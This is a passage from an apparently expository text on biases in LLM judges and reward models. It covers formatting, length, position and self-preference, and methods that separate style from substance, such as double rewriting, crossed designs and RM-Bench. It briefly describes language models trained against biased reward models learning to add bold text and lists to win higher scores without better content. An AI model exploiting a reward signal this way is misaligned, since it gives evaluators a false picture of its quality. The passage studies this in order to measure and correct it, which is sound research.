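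Automated judges also have preferences that people don't share. *From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) compared winning and losing answers in several public datasets. People and GPT-4 both favoured longer answers, bold text and lists, but GPT-4's preferences were generally stronger, and it also favoured emoji and links. To isolate each feature, the researchers deleted it from answers that contained it and had GPT-4 Turbo compare the two versions. GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold text 89.5% of the time and the version with emoji 87% of the time, counting ties as half a win.

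### When a preference counts as a bias

If people prefer a bulleted list to the same content in prose, a judge meant to predict their choices should prefer it too. On this view, a judge is biased only if its preference differs from people's. This definition works only when the judge is meant to measure human preference rather than correctness, because people also mistake polish for accuracy.

*Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026; not the Turing test study of the same name) applied this definition to markdown, the codes that produce headings, bullets and bold type. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote the same content once with markdown and once in plain prose. Five LLM judges compared the versions, and two people judged 30 of the pairs.

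| Judge | Chose markdown | Difference from people, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Two people | 57% | – |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% | +40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 90% | +33 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 83% | +27 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 73% | +17 |
| GPT-4o | 53% | −3 |

The human figure is very uncertain. Soumik was one of the two annotators, and they agreed on only 53% of the pairs. A third volunteer chose the first answer all 30 times, so Soumik excluded those verdicts. He estimates that people's true rate could be as high as 70%. Gemini 2.5 Pro would still be 27 points above that, but Llama would be only slightly above it.

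Bharadwaj and colleagues collected more human verdicts and tested five features: length, structure, jargon, flattery (agreeing with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 questions and had GPT-4o answer each one, rewrite the answer to add the feature, and then rewrite that version to remove it. They compared the two rewritten versions so that a judge couldn't tell them apart only by the traces that rewriting leaves. Three people judged each pair, and the majority verdict counted.

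The researchers define a judge's *skew* as the share of pairs in which it prefers the version with the feature, and its *miscalibration* as the share in which it disagrees with the human majority. A judge can match people's skew and still be badly miscalibrated. For example, the judge and people might each choose the flattering answer half of the time, but in different pairs.

On average, four reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, compared with 33.7% for people. The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, compared with 20.9% for people. Three LLM judges chose the flattering answer about 75% to 85% of the time, while people chose it about half the time. Overall, the reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some of that disagreement comes from noise in the human verdicts, since on average only 72% to 86% of the annotators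 sided with the majority, depending on the feature.

The result for structure conflicts with Soumik's. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, but people chose it about as often, so by this definition the models had no bias towards structure. The choice of questions may explain part of the conflict. In Soumik's full set of pairs, Claude always chose markdown for mathematics and factual questions but had no preference in creative writing, where GPT-4o leaned towards prose. Soumik suggests that headings and lists may make technical answers easier to read. The size of a judge's bias towards markdown therefore varies with the questions and the readers.

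A judge's preference for formatting can reverse with the length of the text. In *The Test Oracle Problem in Synthetic LLM-as-Judge Corpora*, Ballı (2026) put a single bullet in front of Turkish answers. DeepSeek chose the bulleted version 43% of the time when answers were one or two words long and 81% of the time when they had at least 16 words. Gemini 3.5 Flash almost never chose the bullet, although Soumik's Gemini judges strongly preferred markdown, but one bullet is a much smaller change than a full layout. Ballı also always showed the two versions in the same order, so a preference for one position may have affected these figures.

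Ballı's short answers came from a bug that cut off one model's text after five tokens. The bug also made another judge, GLM, look much worse at spotting false answers in Turkish than in English. That difference persisted when Ballı increased the sample from 50 to 500 items, but vanished when he fixed the bug. He found the bug only by reading some of the answers.

### Longer answers and swapped answers

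*PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) compared twelve LLM judges with people on 2,205 pairs of answers in seven languages. The judges chose the longer answer in 64.9% of comparisons, and people chose it in 60.2%. On overall quality, the judges and people differed by only 0.2 points when the answers were similar in length. When one answer was at least twice as long as the other, the judges favoured the longer one 9.1 points more often than people did.

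People therefore share most of the preference for longer answers. The rest may not be a preference for length itself, because longer answers also differed in content. The human labels are also an imperfect standard, because only one annotator labelled each pair before a second person reviewed it.

Soumik came closer to isolating length by having a model expand short answers without adding facts, from 64 words to 178 on average. He subtracted the share of verdicts for the shorter version from the share for the longer one. The difference was +0.44 for Llama, +0.40 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and +0.24 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, so all three favoured the longer version. GPT-4o was almost neutral (−0.04) and Claude slightly favoured the shorter version (−0.12). All five judges could recognise missing content, choosing a complete answer over a copy with more than half of its text cut off at least 88% of the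 time.

The order of the answers had a larger effect. When Mikhailov and colleagues swapped the two answers, the judges kept 64.8% of their verdicts on average, ranging from 31% for Qwen2.5-7B, a small model, to 87% for Claude Sonnet 4. In 15.0% of cases, the judges chose whichever answer came first in both orders, and in 4.2% they chose whichever came second.

A judge can have no average preference for either position and still change its verdicts when the answers are swapped. Gemini 2.5 Pro had almost no average preference, but 13% of its verdicts changed after the swap. Soumik tested for position bias by showing each judge two identical answers, which it could call a tie, and concluded that the bias is negligible in modern judges. Llama 3.3-70B did well on that test but kept only 71% of its verdicts in PRIMEAPE.

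Some reversals are just random noise, but noise has a limit. Suppose a judge must choose one answer, ignores order and picks answer X with probability $p$ each time. Its verdicts in the two orders then differ with probability

$$2p(1-p) \le \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that judges from four families of open-weight models reversed 55.4% of their verdicts when the order of the outputs was swapped, and Google's Gemma 2 reversed 78.8%. Rates above 50% mean that order decided many of the verdicts.

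Evaluators usually handle position bias by asking the judge for a verdict in each order and counting the pair as a tie if the two verdicts differ. Neither answer then gains from its position, but a judge that reverses half of its verdicts when the order changes yields a preference on only half of the pairs.

Adding judges helps less than one might expect because they make the same mistakes. The five best judges in PRIMEAPE agreed with each other (kappa of 0.46) more than with people (0.28). On 8.9% of comparisons, all five gave the same verdict and the human annotator disagreed. A majority vote of the five was no more accurate than the best single judge.

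### What a better prompt can fix

Soumik tested nine ways of improving a judge without retraining it. One had the judge analyse the answers step by step before its verdict. The most elaborate one he reports in detail added a list of five criteria to this analysis, ran the judge with the answers in both orders, and counted disagreements between the two runs as ties. The table shows how often the judges' verdicts matched the human labels on MT-Bench, a set of ordinary comparisons, and the answer key on LLMBar, where the worse answer is superficially attractive.

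| Judge | MT-Bench: plain prompt | Step by step | Combined | LLMBar: plain prompt | Step by step | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.2% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 65.2% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.4% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 66.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
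| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |

The combined method clearly helped Claude and Gemini 2.5 Flash on MT-Bench. It doubles the number of judge calls, but each verdict still cost only about $0.001 with Flash, compared with $0.015 with Claude. On LLMBar, the same method made three judges worse. One answer in each LLMBar pair is always better, so every tie verdict is a mistake, whereas people called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties. Flash and Llama called far more ties with the combined method than with the plain prompt, which probably accounts for some of their improvement on MT-Bench.

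The combined method raised Claude's agreement with people by 11.5 points but also slightly increased its preference for markdown, from 0.68 to 0.73 on the same scale as the padding scores. Step-by-step analysis reduced this preference to 0.49 for Claude and from 0.76 to 0.60 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, though both remained strong. It also made GPT-4o, which had been almost neutral about padding, favor it (+0.26). Soumik recommends giving all answers the same formatting before judging them, which removes the cue instead of asking the judge to ignore it.

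Asking a judge to explain its verdicts doesn't reliably improve them. In PRIMEAPE, explanations raised the average score slightly when the judge rated all five criteria at once and lowered it when the judge rated each separately. The explanations were coherent even when the verdicts were wrong. Human readers could tell from the explanation alone which answer the judge had chosen in 87% of these cases, and the explanation pointed to the right answer in only 2%. A developer who checks only whether the reasoning supports the verdict will miss most of these errors.

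### Recognising which model wrote the text

A judge can also do well by favouring whichever model usually wins. Yang and colleagues (2026) found this in an audit of EmoPrefer, a benchmark in which people watch a video clip and choose the more accurate of two AI-written descriptions of someone's emotions. A model then has to predict their choice, supposedly by checking the descriptions against the video.

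A simple regression that used only the length of each description and the name of the model that wrote it scored 65.8 on a measure close to the percentage of correct predictions. A judge that the researchers had trained on the video, sound and text scored 66.8. The trained judge didn't receive the models' names, but it could have inferred them from the text, since a basic word-count classifier could identify which of seven models had written a description 99.5% of the time.

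The models' win rates ranged from 32% to 79%, so a rule that always picks the model with the higher win rate matched 66% of the human choices. On the pairs where this rule was wrong, the trained judges still agreed with it 63% to 80% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A judge that had never trained on these labels agreed with the rule on 64% of those pairs, so the trained judges didn't learn their whole preference for the higher-win-rate models from this dataset.

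The judges may be slightly better than these figures suggest, because only one person labelled each pair and some labels are probably careless. If the model that usually wins did write the better description, but a careless label went against it, a judge that correctly chose it would be marked wrong. A model's win rate may also reflect how accurate its descriptions are. But adding video and sound hardly improved the scores, so a good score on this benchmark is no evidence that a judge has checked anything against the video.

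### Self-preference

A model's style matters even more if the judge is the same model. Researchers have often reported that LLM judges favour their own answers, but a good model should often prefer its own answers because they are better. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), for example, the judge with the largest apparent self-preference, Kimi K2.6, also received some of the highest ratings from the other judges. After the researchers controlled for quality and excluded two judges that discriminated poorly, no judge favoured its own answers on average.

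*Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) controlled for quality by comparing a judge's verdicts with those of three other models. Qwen2.5-72B gave its own answers a 52.3% win rate against Llama-3.1-70B, while Llama gave them 50.0% and the three outside models gave them 54.5%. Qwen had therefore, if anything, underrated itself, although a comparison with Llama's verdicts alone would have suggested self-preference. Small models seemed far more biased. Qwen2.5-0.5B rated its own answers 41.7 points higher than the outside models did, compared with only 2.1 points for the 14B version.

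However, the small model may only have been guessing. If its answers should lose nearly every time, random verdicts will still give them half the wins. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing the judge's own inferior answer with an inferior answer from another model. If the judge votes for both equally often, it is confused about the question rather than favouring itself. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5 judges on AlpacaEval questions.

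| Size of judge | Average vote for its own inferior answer | Excess over another model's inferior answer, in points |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 |
| 3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| 7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| 14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| 32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |

The smallest judge was guessing. The larger ones made fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes favoured their own answers, so the trend with size reverses, at least in this family. Across all the models and datasets that Roytburg and colleagues tested, they attribute 89.6% of the measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty, and about half of the results lost statistical significance.

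Awuni and colleagues tested whether judges favour other models from their own family. Each judge scored answers from its own and other families, but never its own answers. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's answers 62.0% of the available credit, while judges from other families gave them 54.4%. The Yi judge gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the others gave them 42.1%. Both families therefore gained 7.6 points from a related judge, but comparing the scores each judge gave to different families would have shown bias only in the Qwen judge.

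Awuni and colleagues found an average gain of 6.7 points across four families, and it didn't shrink when they controlled for human verdicts on the same answers. Mikhailov and colleagues found gains of 5 to 11 points in nine of the twelve combinations they tested. Gains this large matter because many models are close in quality. In the top ten of a length-controlled AlpacaEval ranking, eight of the nine gaps between neighbouring models are smaller than 6.7 points.

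Familiar wording probably explains much of what remains. On average, the judge gave each token of a related model's answer about twice the probability it gave a token of an unrelated model's answer. When Awuni and colleagues added this predictability to their regression, the family effect fell by 61%. They don't claim that predictability causes the preference, but an experiment by Chen and colleagues is consistent with that explanation. Having another model rewrite both answers in a single "attractive" style cut the apparent self-preference of Llama-3.1-8B from 18.7 points to 7.2. Neither result requires a judge to recognise its own work, because a judge that scores predictable text higher will favour its own family anyway.

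### Training on biased scores

Judge bias distorts rankings in a benchmark, but in a reward model it can change how the next model writes. Zhang and colleagues showed that a small amount of data can create such a bias. They removed every answer with lists from a training set, and a reward model trained on the rest was neutral, choosing a list over the same content without one 51% of the time. They then added pairs of answers that were identical except for a list, with the list version marked as better. When these pairs made up 0.7% of the data, the reward model chose the list 77.5% of the time. Adding the same share of pairs favoring bold text raised the preference for bold from 57.5% to 88%.

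Such a small number of examples could have a large effect because the two answers in each example differed only in whether they had a list, and nothing in the remaining data contradicted that pattern. Ordinary training data are messier, so a 0.7% imbalance there would probably matter less.

The researchers then used the reward models to train language models. In one method, the language model writes five answers to each prompt and learns to prefer the highest-scoring one to the lowest-scoring one. Suppose one answer in five contains bold text and the reward model always ranks such answers first. The chance that at least one of the five contains bold text is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%, so about two thirds of the preferred answers will contain it. Adding bold text is also easier than improving an answer's content.

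The trained models used more bold text and lists, even when the reward model had no deliberately added bias. The effect was stronger when the language model kept writing new answers for the reward model to score during training. A developer who evaluates such a model with a judge that also favors bold text will see higher scores whether or not the content has improved.

Bharadwaj and colleagues tried to repair reward models with counterfactual training data. They took pairs in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as jargon, added the feature to the losing answer, and still labelled the other answer the winner. With 500 to 1,000 new examples per feature, average miscalibration fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and accuracy on a standard reward-model test hardly changed.

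Most of the improvement came from vagueness (down 23 points) and jargon (down 17). Changes for the other three features were small enough to be due to chance, including rises of about 4 or 5 points in miscalibration for structure and flattery. The method may train a reward model to penalize a feature rather than ignore it, because in the new pairs the feature appears only in the losing answer. That helps with vagueness, which is usually a fault, but the reward models had already favored structure about as much as people did.

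Fixing one bias can also leave another in place or make it worse. Zhang and colleagues tested OffsetBias, a reward model that other researchers had retrained to correct several known biases. It chose bold text 77.5% of the time, down from 95.5% for the model it was based on, but it chose lists 84% of the time, up from 68.5%.

Deleting formatted answers from the training data removed 57% of Zhang and colleagues' pairs and made the reward model less accurate. They did better with a reward model that produces two scores, one for quality and one for format. Training fits the two scores together to the recorded preferences and penalizes the quality score for rising or falling with the amount of formatting. The developer then discards the format score. This method reduced the preferences for bold and lists from about 90% to 50.5% and 53%, respectively, with almost no loss of accuracy.

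Like style control in an arena, this method can remove real quality along with the formatting. When Yang and colleagues applied a similar method to the emotion descriptions, separating out length and the writer's win rate, the remaining content score was no better than chance. Either the method had removed useful information or the judge had learned little beyond those two cues. A judge that can't use a misleading cue still needs some way to recognise quality, and many lack one. In *Beyond Correctness* (2026), which used creative writing without obvious errors, reward models that output only a score agreed with expert annotators 52.7% of the time, and LLM judges 53.9%. The best reward model that reasoned before its verdict reached 81.8% in English.

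## Designing a comparison that separates style from the trait

Regression and retraining deal with style after the texts exist. An experimenter can also control the texts, the information judges receive, and how they give their verdicts.

### Matching the outputs

The simplest control is to make the outputs alike in the suspected cue, so that the cue can't explain the judge's verdict. The experimenter can cap the outputs' length, correct their grammar, strip out their formatting, or keep only the pairs that already match.

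A loose length cap doesn't make answers equally long. Under one, GPT-4's moral answers were still 25% longer than the students'. Even a strict cap leaves other cues in place. Sun, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models*, trained a classifier to identify which of four models had written an answer. It was right 96.3% of the time on ordinary answers, 93.0% when the models had to write a single paragraph of at most 100 words, and 91.4% when they had to use plain text.

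Keeping only matched pairs also discards data. In their audit of emotion descriptions, Yang and colleagues kept the pairs that differed in length by less than 15%, which left 310 of 1,625. The rule that used only each description's length and author scored just 1.4 points lower on these pairs, because it relied mostly on the author's name.

The researchers therefore recommend balancing the winners within each pairing of models. If model A won 70 of its 100 comparisons with model B, a benchmark could keep 30 wins for each, so that recognising which model wrote an answer would no longer help a judge. The balanced set tests judges better but can't be used to rank A and B, because it removes A's lead.

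Matching also makes outputs less typical of their source. A model that normally writes 400 words may have to drop its caveats to fit into 100. The experiment then measures how well the model writes short answers, which may not be what its users see.

### Rewriting one answer

Rewriting an answer to change one cue while keeping the same source produces a *counterfactual pair*, two versions that ideally differ only in that cue. If judges prefer one version, the cue caused the preference.

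A simple program can make some edits, such as deleting bold type, and another can check them. Ballı tested this with a program that was meant to change a number in 50 sentences but was made to skip 20 of them at random. Comparing each sentence with its original caught every skipped edit. Text written by a language model has no such check, because a program can't easily tell a cut-off answer from a short one. After a bug cut off his own test answers, Ballı advised researchers to read 15 to 20 texts from each condition before computing any statistics.

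Changing length or tone usually requires a language model, which may alter the meaning. In *How Robust Is Multimodal Claim Verification to LLM Rewriting?* (2026), annotators judged 81.8% of rewritten claims consistent with the originals, but they often disagreed about which ones had changed (kappa of 0.25). *A Ship of Theseus* (2023) found that language models also shift the texts they paraphrase towards their own style. A comparison between an original and its rewrite therefore tests the chosen cue together with whatever else the rewriter changed.

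Smaller edits reduce this problem. In *RewardExplainer* (2026), a language model quotes the passages that show a certain feature, then edits around those passages and tries to leave everything else unchanged, including any errors.

A placebo edit can measure the effect of editing itself. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) studies systems that answer questions from retrieved documents. The researchers masked the correct answer in a document and, separately, masked another passage with the same number of words. Subtracting the second effect from the first leaves the effect of losing the answer. An experiment on style could likewise include a rewrite that leaves the suspected cue unchanged.

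### Rewriting twice

*RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2024) rewrites each answer twice, first to change the cue and then to change it back. Comparing the two rewrites with each other, rather than with the original, cancels the traces the rewriter leaves.

Suppose the cue adds $a$ to a reward model's score. Let $e_0$ be the contribution of everything else in the original answer, and $e_1$ and $e_2$ the corresponding contributions in the first and second rewrites. If the original has the cue, then

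$$\text{original} - \text{first rewrite} = a + e_0 - e_1,$$

$$\text{second rewrite} - \text{first rewrite} = a + e_2 - e_1.$$

If the rewriter leaves the same traces both times, $e_1$ and $e_2$ cancel and only $a$ remains. They only need to be equal on average, because the method averages over many answers.

Reber and colleagues compared single and double rewrites using a cue that shouldn't matter, whether a film review starts with a vowel. They added typing errors only to the reviews that did. When they asked GPT-4o to make one of these reviews start with a consonant, it also corrected the typing errors, and the score rose from −7.6 to −5.6. A second rewrite, which started with a vowel again, also scored −5.6. Comparing the original with the first rewrite would suggest that the vowel lowered the score by 2 points, whereas comparing the two rewrites correctly gives an effect of zero.

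As the researchers added more typing errors, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, and so did a simple comparison of average scores. The double-rewrite estimate stayed close to zero. Rewriting 25,000 reviews twice cost about $60.

When Reber and colleagues applied double rewriting to leading reward models, length had a much smaller effect than in a simple comparison of long and short answers. They think reported length bias may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. But Bharadwaj and colleagues later used double rewriting on other reward models, and those models still chose the longer version considerably more often than people did.

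The method works under two assumptions. One is that the traces don't depend on the direction of the rewrite. This is doubtful for length, because a rewriter has to add content to make a text longer. In a sample pair from Bharadwaj and colleagues, the short answer lists three benefits of exercise. The long one also recommends at least 30 minutes of activity a day, such as jogging or cycling, and mentions cortisol, so it contains more advice and more technical language. Rewriting twice doesn't remove these differences.

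The other assumption is that the effects are additive. It fails if, for example, a typing error counts more against a formal answer than against a chatty one. Reber and colleagues also acknowledge that there is no answer key for the quality of a rewrite, so the experimenter still has to read the texts.

### Using rewrites to weight a panel of judges

Rewrites can also help when combining the scores of several judges who share a bias. Shin and Sala (2026), in *VoirDire*, prove that the scores alone may not be enough to tell which part of the judges' agreement comes from quality. In their simplified model, quality and style each move the judges' scores in a characteristic pattern. Swapping the two patterns leaves the distribution of scores unchanged, so collecting more scores wouldn't help distinguish them.

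One method has the same judges score some answers before and after a change in formatting, length or order. It then gives less weight to the combinations of judges whose scores changed most. On votes from Chatbot Arena, a panel of 20 small open-weight judges agreed with people 64.6% of the time with this method, compared with 51.7% for a majority vote and 59.6% for the best alternative. The method did best on 11 of the 12 datasets tested.

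Shin and Sala compare originals with single rewrites, so the rewriter's traces count as style. This does little harm here because the traces, like style, are irrelevant to quality. A rewrite that accidentally removes useful content does more harm, because the method may then give judges less weight for noticing the loss.

### Crossing substance with style

A crossed design varies quality and style independently. Suppose an experimenter writes a good and a bad answer to each question, each in a plain and a polished version, and gets these invented results.

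| Comparison | First answer wins |
|---|---|
| Good and polished against bad and plain | 85% |
| Good and plain against bad and polished | 55% |

The first result alone would suggest an excellent judge. But polish helps the good answer in the first comparison and hurts it in the second. If the effects of substance $s$ and polish $p$ add up on the log-odds scale, then

$$s + p = \ln\frac{0.85}{0.15} = 1.73, \qquad s - p = \ln\frac{0.55}{0.45} = 0.20.$$

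Solving these gives $s = 0.97$ and $p = 0.77$. Without any difference in style, the good answer should win about 72% of the time. Between two answers with the same content, the polished one should win about 68%.

A third condition can test that last prediction by showing judges the plain and polished versions of the same answer. With 400 independent verdicts in each condition, a result between about 62% and 74% would be consistent with the prediction. A result of 85% would be inconsistent with it, and could mean that judges rely on polish more when they find no difference in content, or that the polishing also improved the content.

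The two numbers apply only to these answers, not to the judge in general. Subtler errors in the bad answers would reduce $s$, and lighter polish would reduce $p$.

### RM-Bench

*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) is a crossed test for reward models, with more than 1,300 questions on general knowledge, mathematics, programming and safety. Each question comes with a right and a wrong answer. For mathematics and programming, the researchers sampled many answers from GPT-4o and checked them automatically. For general knowledge, they had the model insert factual errors into correct answers, and human annotators checked the results.

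Each answer appears in three styles: short, detailed in plain text, and detailed with markdown. Pairing every version of the right answer with every version of the wrong one gives nine comparisons per question. The right answer has the more elaborate style in the three "Easy" comparisons, the styles match in the three "Normal" ones, and the wrong answer has the more elaborate style in the three "Hard" ones. A judge that always picked the more elaborate answer would get all the Easy comparisons right and all the Hard ones wrong.

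In October 2024, the best model overall, Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B, scored 89.0% on Easy but only 46.6% on Hard, worse than guessing. On Hard, it scored 28.4% in mathematics and 30.7% in programming. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) presents a model of the same size, trained on a much larger and more carefully selected set of preferences, that scores 93.5% on Hard.

The table adds estimates of $s$ and $p$, computed from the Easy and Hard scores as in the invented example. These estimates are rough because each score averages over questions of unequal difficulty.

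| Reward model | Easy | Normal | Hard | Substance ($s$) | Style ($p$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B (2024) | 89.0% | 74.7% | 46.6% | 0.98 | 1.11 |
| SOLAR-10.7B-Instruct (2024) | 57.5% | 67.6% | 69.4% | 0.56 | −0.26 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, 0.6B (2025) | 90.3% | 78.0% | 54.8% | 1.21 | 1.02 |
| Skywork-Reward-V2, best 8B version (2025) | 97.6% | 96.9% | 93.5% | 3.19 | 0.52 |
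| Gemma 2 9B, ordinary training (2026) | 87.6% | 70.6% | 42.4% | 0.82 | 1.13 |
| Gemma 2 9B, reweighted training (2026) | 73.6% | 69.1% | 56.6% | 0.65 | 0.38 |

For the first model, $s$ predicts a Normal score of 73%, close to the actual 74.7%. SOLAR had the opposite bias and favoured plainer answers, so a high Hard score alone doesn't show that a judge ignores style.

The best 2025 model still has some preference for elaborate answers. It improved mainly because it recognises correct answers far better, so style seldom decides the verdict. The smallest model in the same series, with 0.6 billion parameters, is close to guessing on the Hard level. *Skill-RM* (2026) reports an average of 91.5% across all three levels for a judge based on Qwen3.5-27B, below the 96.0% of the best Skywork model.

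The Gemma results come from *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026). The researchers estimated how each training example affected the model's errors on RM-Bench, then reweighted the examples to raise its Hard score while lowering its Easy score. Hard rose by 14.2 points and Easy fell by 14.0, while Normal fell slightly. The model therefore relied less on style but became no better at recognising right answers. The researchers used RM-Bench to choose the weights, so RM-Bench is not an independent test of the result.

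RM-Bench doesn't hold content fully constant either, because GPT-4o made the short versions by summarising the detailed ones. In the general-knowledge questions, this cut correct answers from about 350 tokens to 40. A judge that prefers a long answer with one error to a very short correct one may be rewarding useful detail as well as length. That explanation is weaker in mathematics, where extra detail doesn't make up for a wrong answer.

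Liu and colleagues also tested whether reward models that score higher on RM-Bench give better results when developers use them to train a language model. The correlation was 0.55, compared with 0.21 for an older test, RewardBench, but it came from only four reward models and wasn't quite statistically significant (p = 0.07).

### What a judge could score without reading

Before crediting a judge with understanding, an experimenter can check how well a program does the same task using only cues such as each answer's length and number of headings, with none of the words. If the program matches the judge's score, the task doesn't show that the judge read the content.

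Formatting alone can reveal which answer is preferred. According to *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), the preferred answers to mathematics questions in RewardBench often put the final result in a box, while the rejected ones put it after the heading "# Answer". A rule that picks the boxed answer could do well on those questions without any arithmetic.

A high baseline doesn't prove that the judge used the same shortcut, because a judge and a rule can reach similar scores by getting different questions right. The experimenter should look separately at the pairs where the rule fails. Suppose a rule is right on 66% of pairs. A judge that is right on 90% of the pairs the rule gets right and 20% of the pairs it gets wrong also scores about 66% overall, but it is mostly following the cue. A judge that is right on 66% of each group gets the same overall score without mostly following the cue.

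A low baseline score rules out only the cues that the program received. A cue may also be a legitimate sign of quality, as when the more complete answer is longer. In that case, the experimenter needs a crossed design to find out whether the judge can recognise quality without that cue.

### Hiding the source

Blinding removes names and labels, so a judge's opinion of a company or of AI in general can't affect the verdict directly. It fails if the judge can recognise the author from the prose.

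Sun and colleagues trained a classifier to identify whether ChatGPT, Claude, Grok, Gemini or DeepSeek had written an answer. It was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. When they removed punctuation and shuffled the words, it was still right 88.9% of the time, so much of the evidence is in word choice. Formatting also provides a lot of evidence, since accuracy was 73.1% when they replaced every word with the same marker and left only the markdown.

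The evidence conflicts on whether paraphrasing solves the problem. Sun and colleagues had GPT-4o mini paraphrase the answers, and the classifier still identified the author 91.4% of the time. *Source Identification Is Not Fitness Testing* (Armstrong, 2026) tested a classifier that identified which of seven models had written a text on financial risk. Its accuracy fell from 98.7% to 53.1% after paraphrasing, and to 29.0% after another model rewrote the texts in the style of company reports.

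The difference probably comes from the training data. Sun and colleagues trained their classifier on paraphrased answers, whereas Armstrong trained one only on originals. When Armstrong included rewritten texts, a similar classifier reached at least 99.3%. Evidence of the source therefore survives rewriting, but rewriting can mislead a judge who knows only a model's usual style. Most people know no more than that, so rewriting may hide the source from them better than from a trained classifier, though neither study tested people.

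Having one model rewrite all the answers also has drawbacks. The rewriter may correct errors that should count against an answer, and an LLM judge may favour the rewriter's style if the two models are related. Summarising hides the source better, cutting the accuracy of identifying it to 58.1% in Sun and colleagues' study, but it also removes much of what the judge should assess.

### Changing the judge's task

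An experimenter can ask for separate scores for correctness and style, so that a judge who enjoys an answer can reward it without calling it correct. This works only if the judge can tell correctness from style. Liu and colleagues examined Nvidia's reward model Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which scores correctness and verbosity separately. Its correctness scores clearly separated right from wrong answers only on safety questions. In mathematics and programming, the scores for right and wrong answers overlapped heavily.

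Giving judges a reliable source makes checking easier, and paying them for correct verdicts gives them more reason to check. Both help only judges who can use the information, and a bonus didn't help the readers of online profiles. Showing judges the passage that settles the question would probably help more than letting them search the web, but their verdicts would then no longer show what ordinary users prefer when they see only the answer.

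Preference tasks have no correct verdicts, so an experimenter can't pay judges for getting them right. The experimenter can still mix in some pairs in which one output is known to be better, including pairs in which the worse output is more polished, and base a bonus on those. If the judges can't tell which pairs these are, they have a reason to read all of them carefully.

Finally, the experimenter can ask judges who they think wrote each answer, to find out whether the blinding worked. This question should come after all the verdicts, because asking it earlier would prompt judges to look for signs of a machine.

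The answers also show how much a leak could matter. Suppose the machine's win rate falls by 10 points when judges correctly identify its response, and rises by 10 when they mistake the human's response for the machine's. If judges are right 70% of the time, the leak lowers the machine's win rate by about $10 \times (0.7 - 0.3) = 4$ points, which is two-thirds of GPT-4's 6-point margin over the students on virtue.

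This calculation needs an estimate of how much judges' beliefs about whether a human or an AI wrote an answer affect their preferences. A separate experiment can provide this estimate by randomly assigning the labels "human" and "AI" to the same answers. Afterwards, the experimenters tell participants that some labels were false. The judges' own guesses can't provide the estimate, because disliking an answer may have led to the guess.
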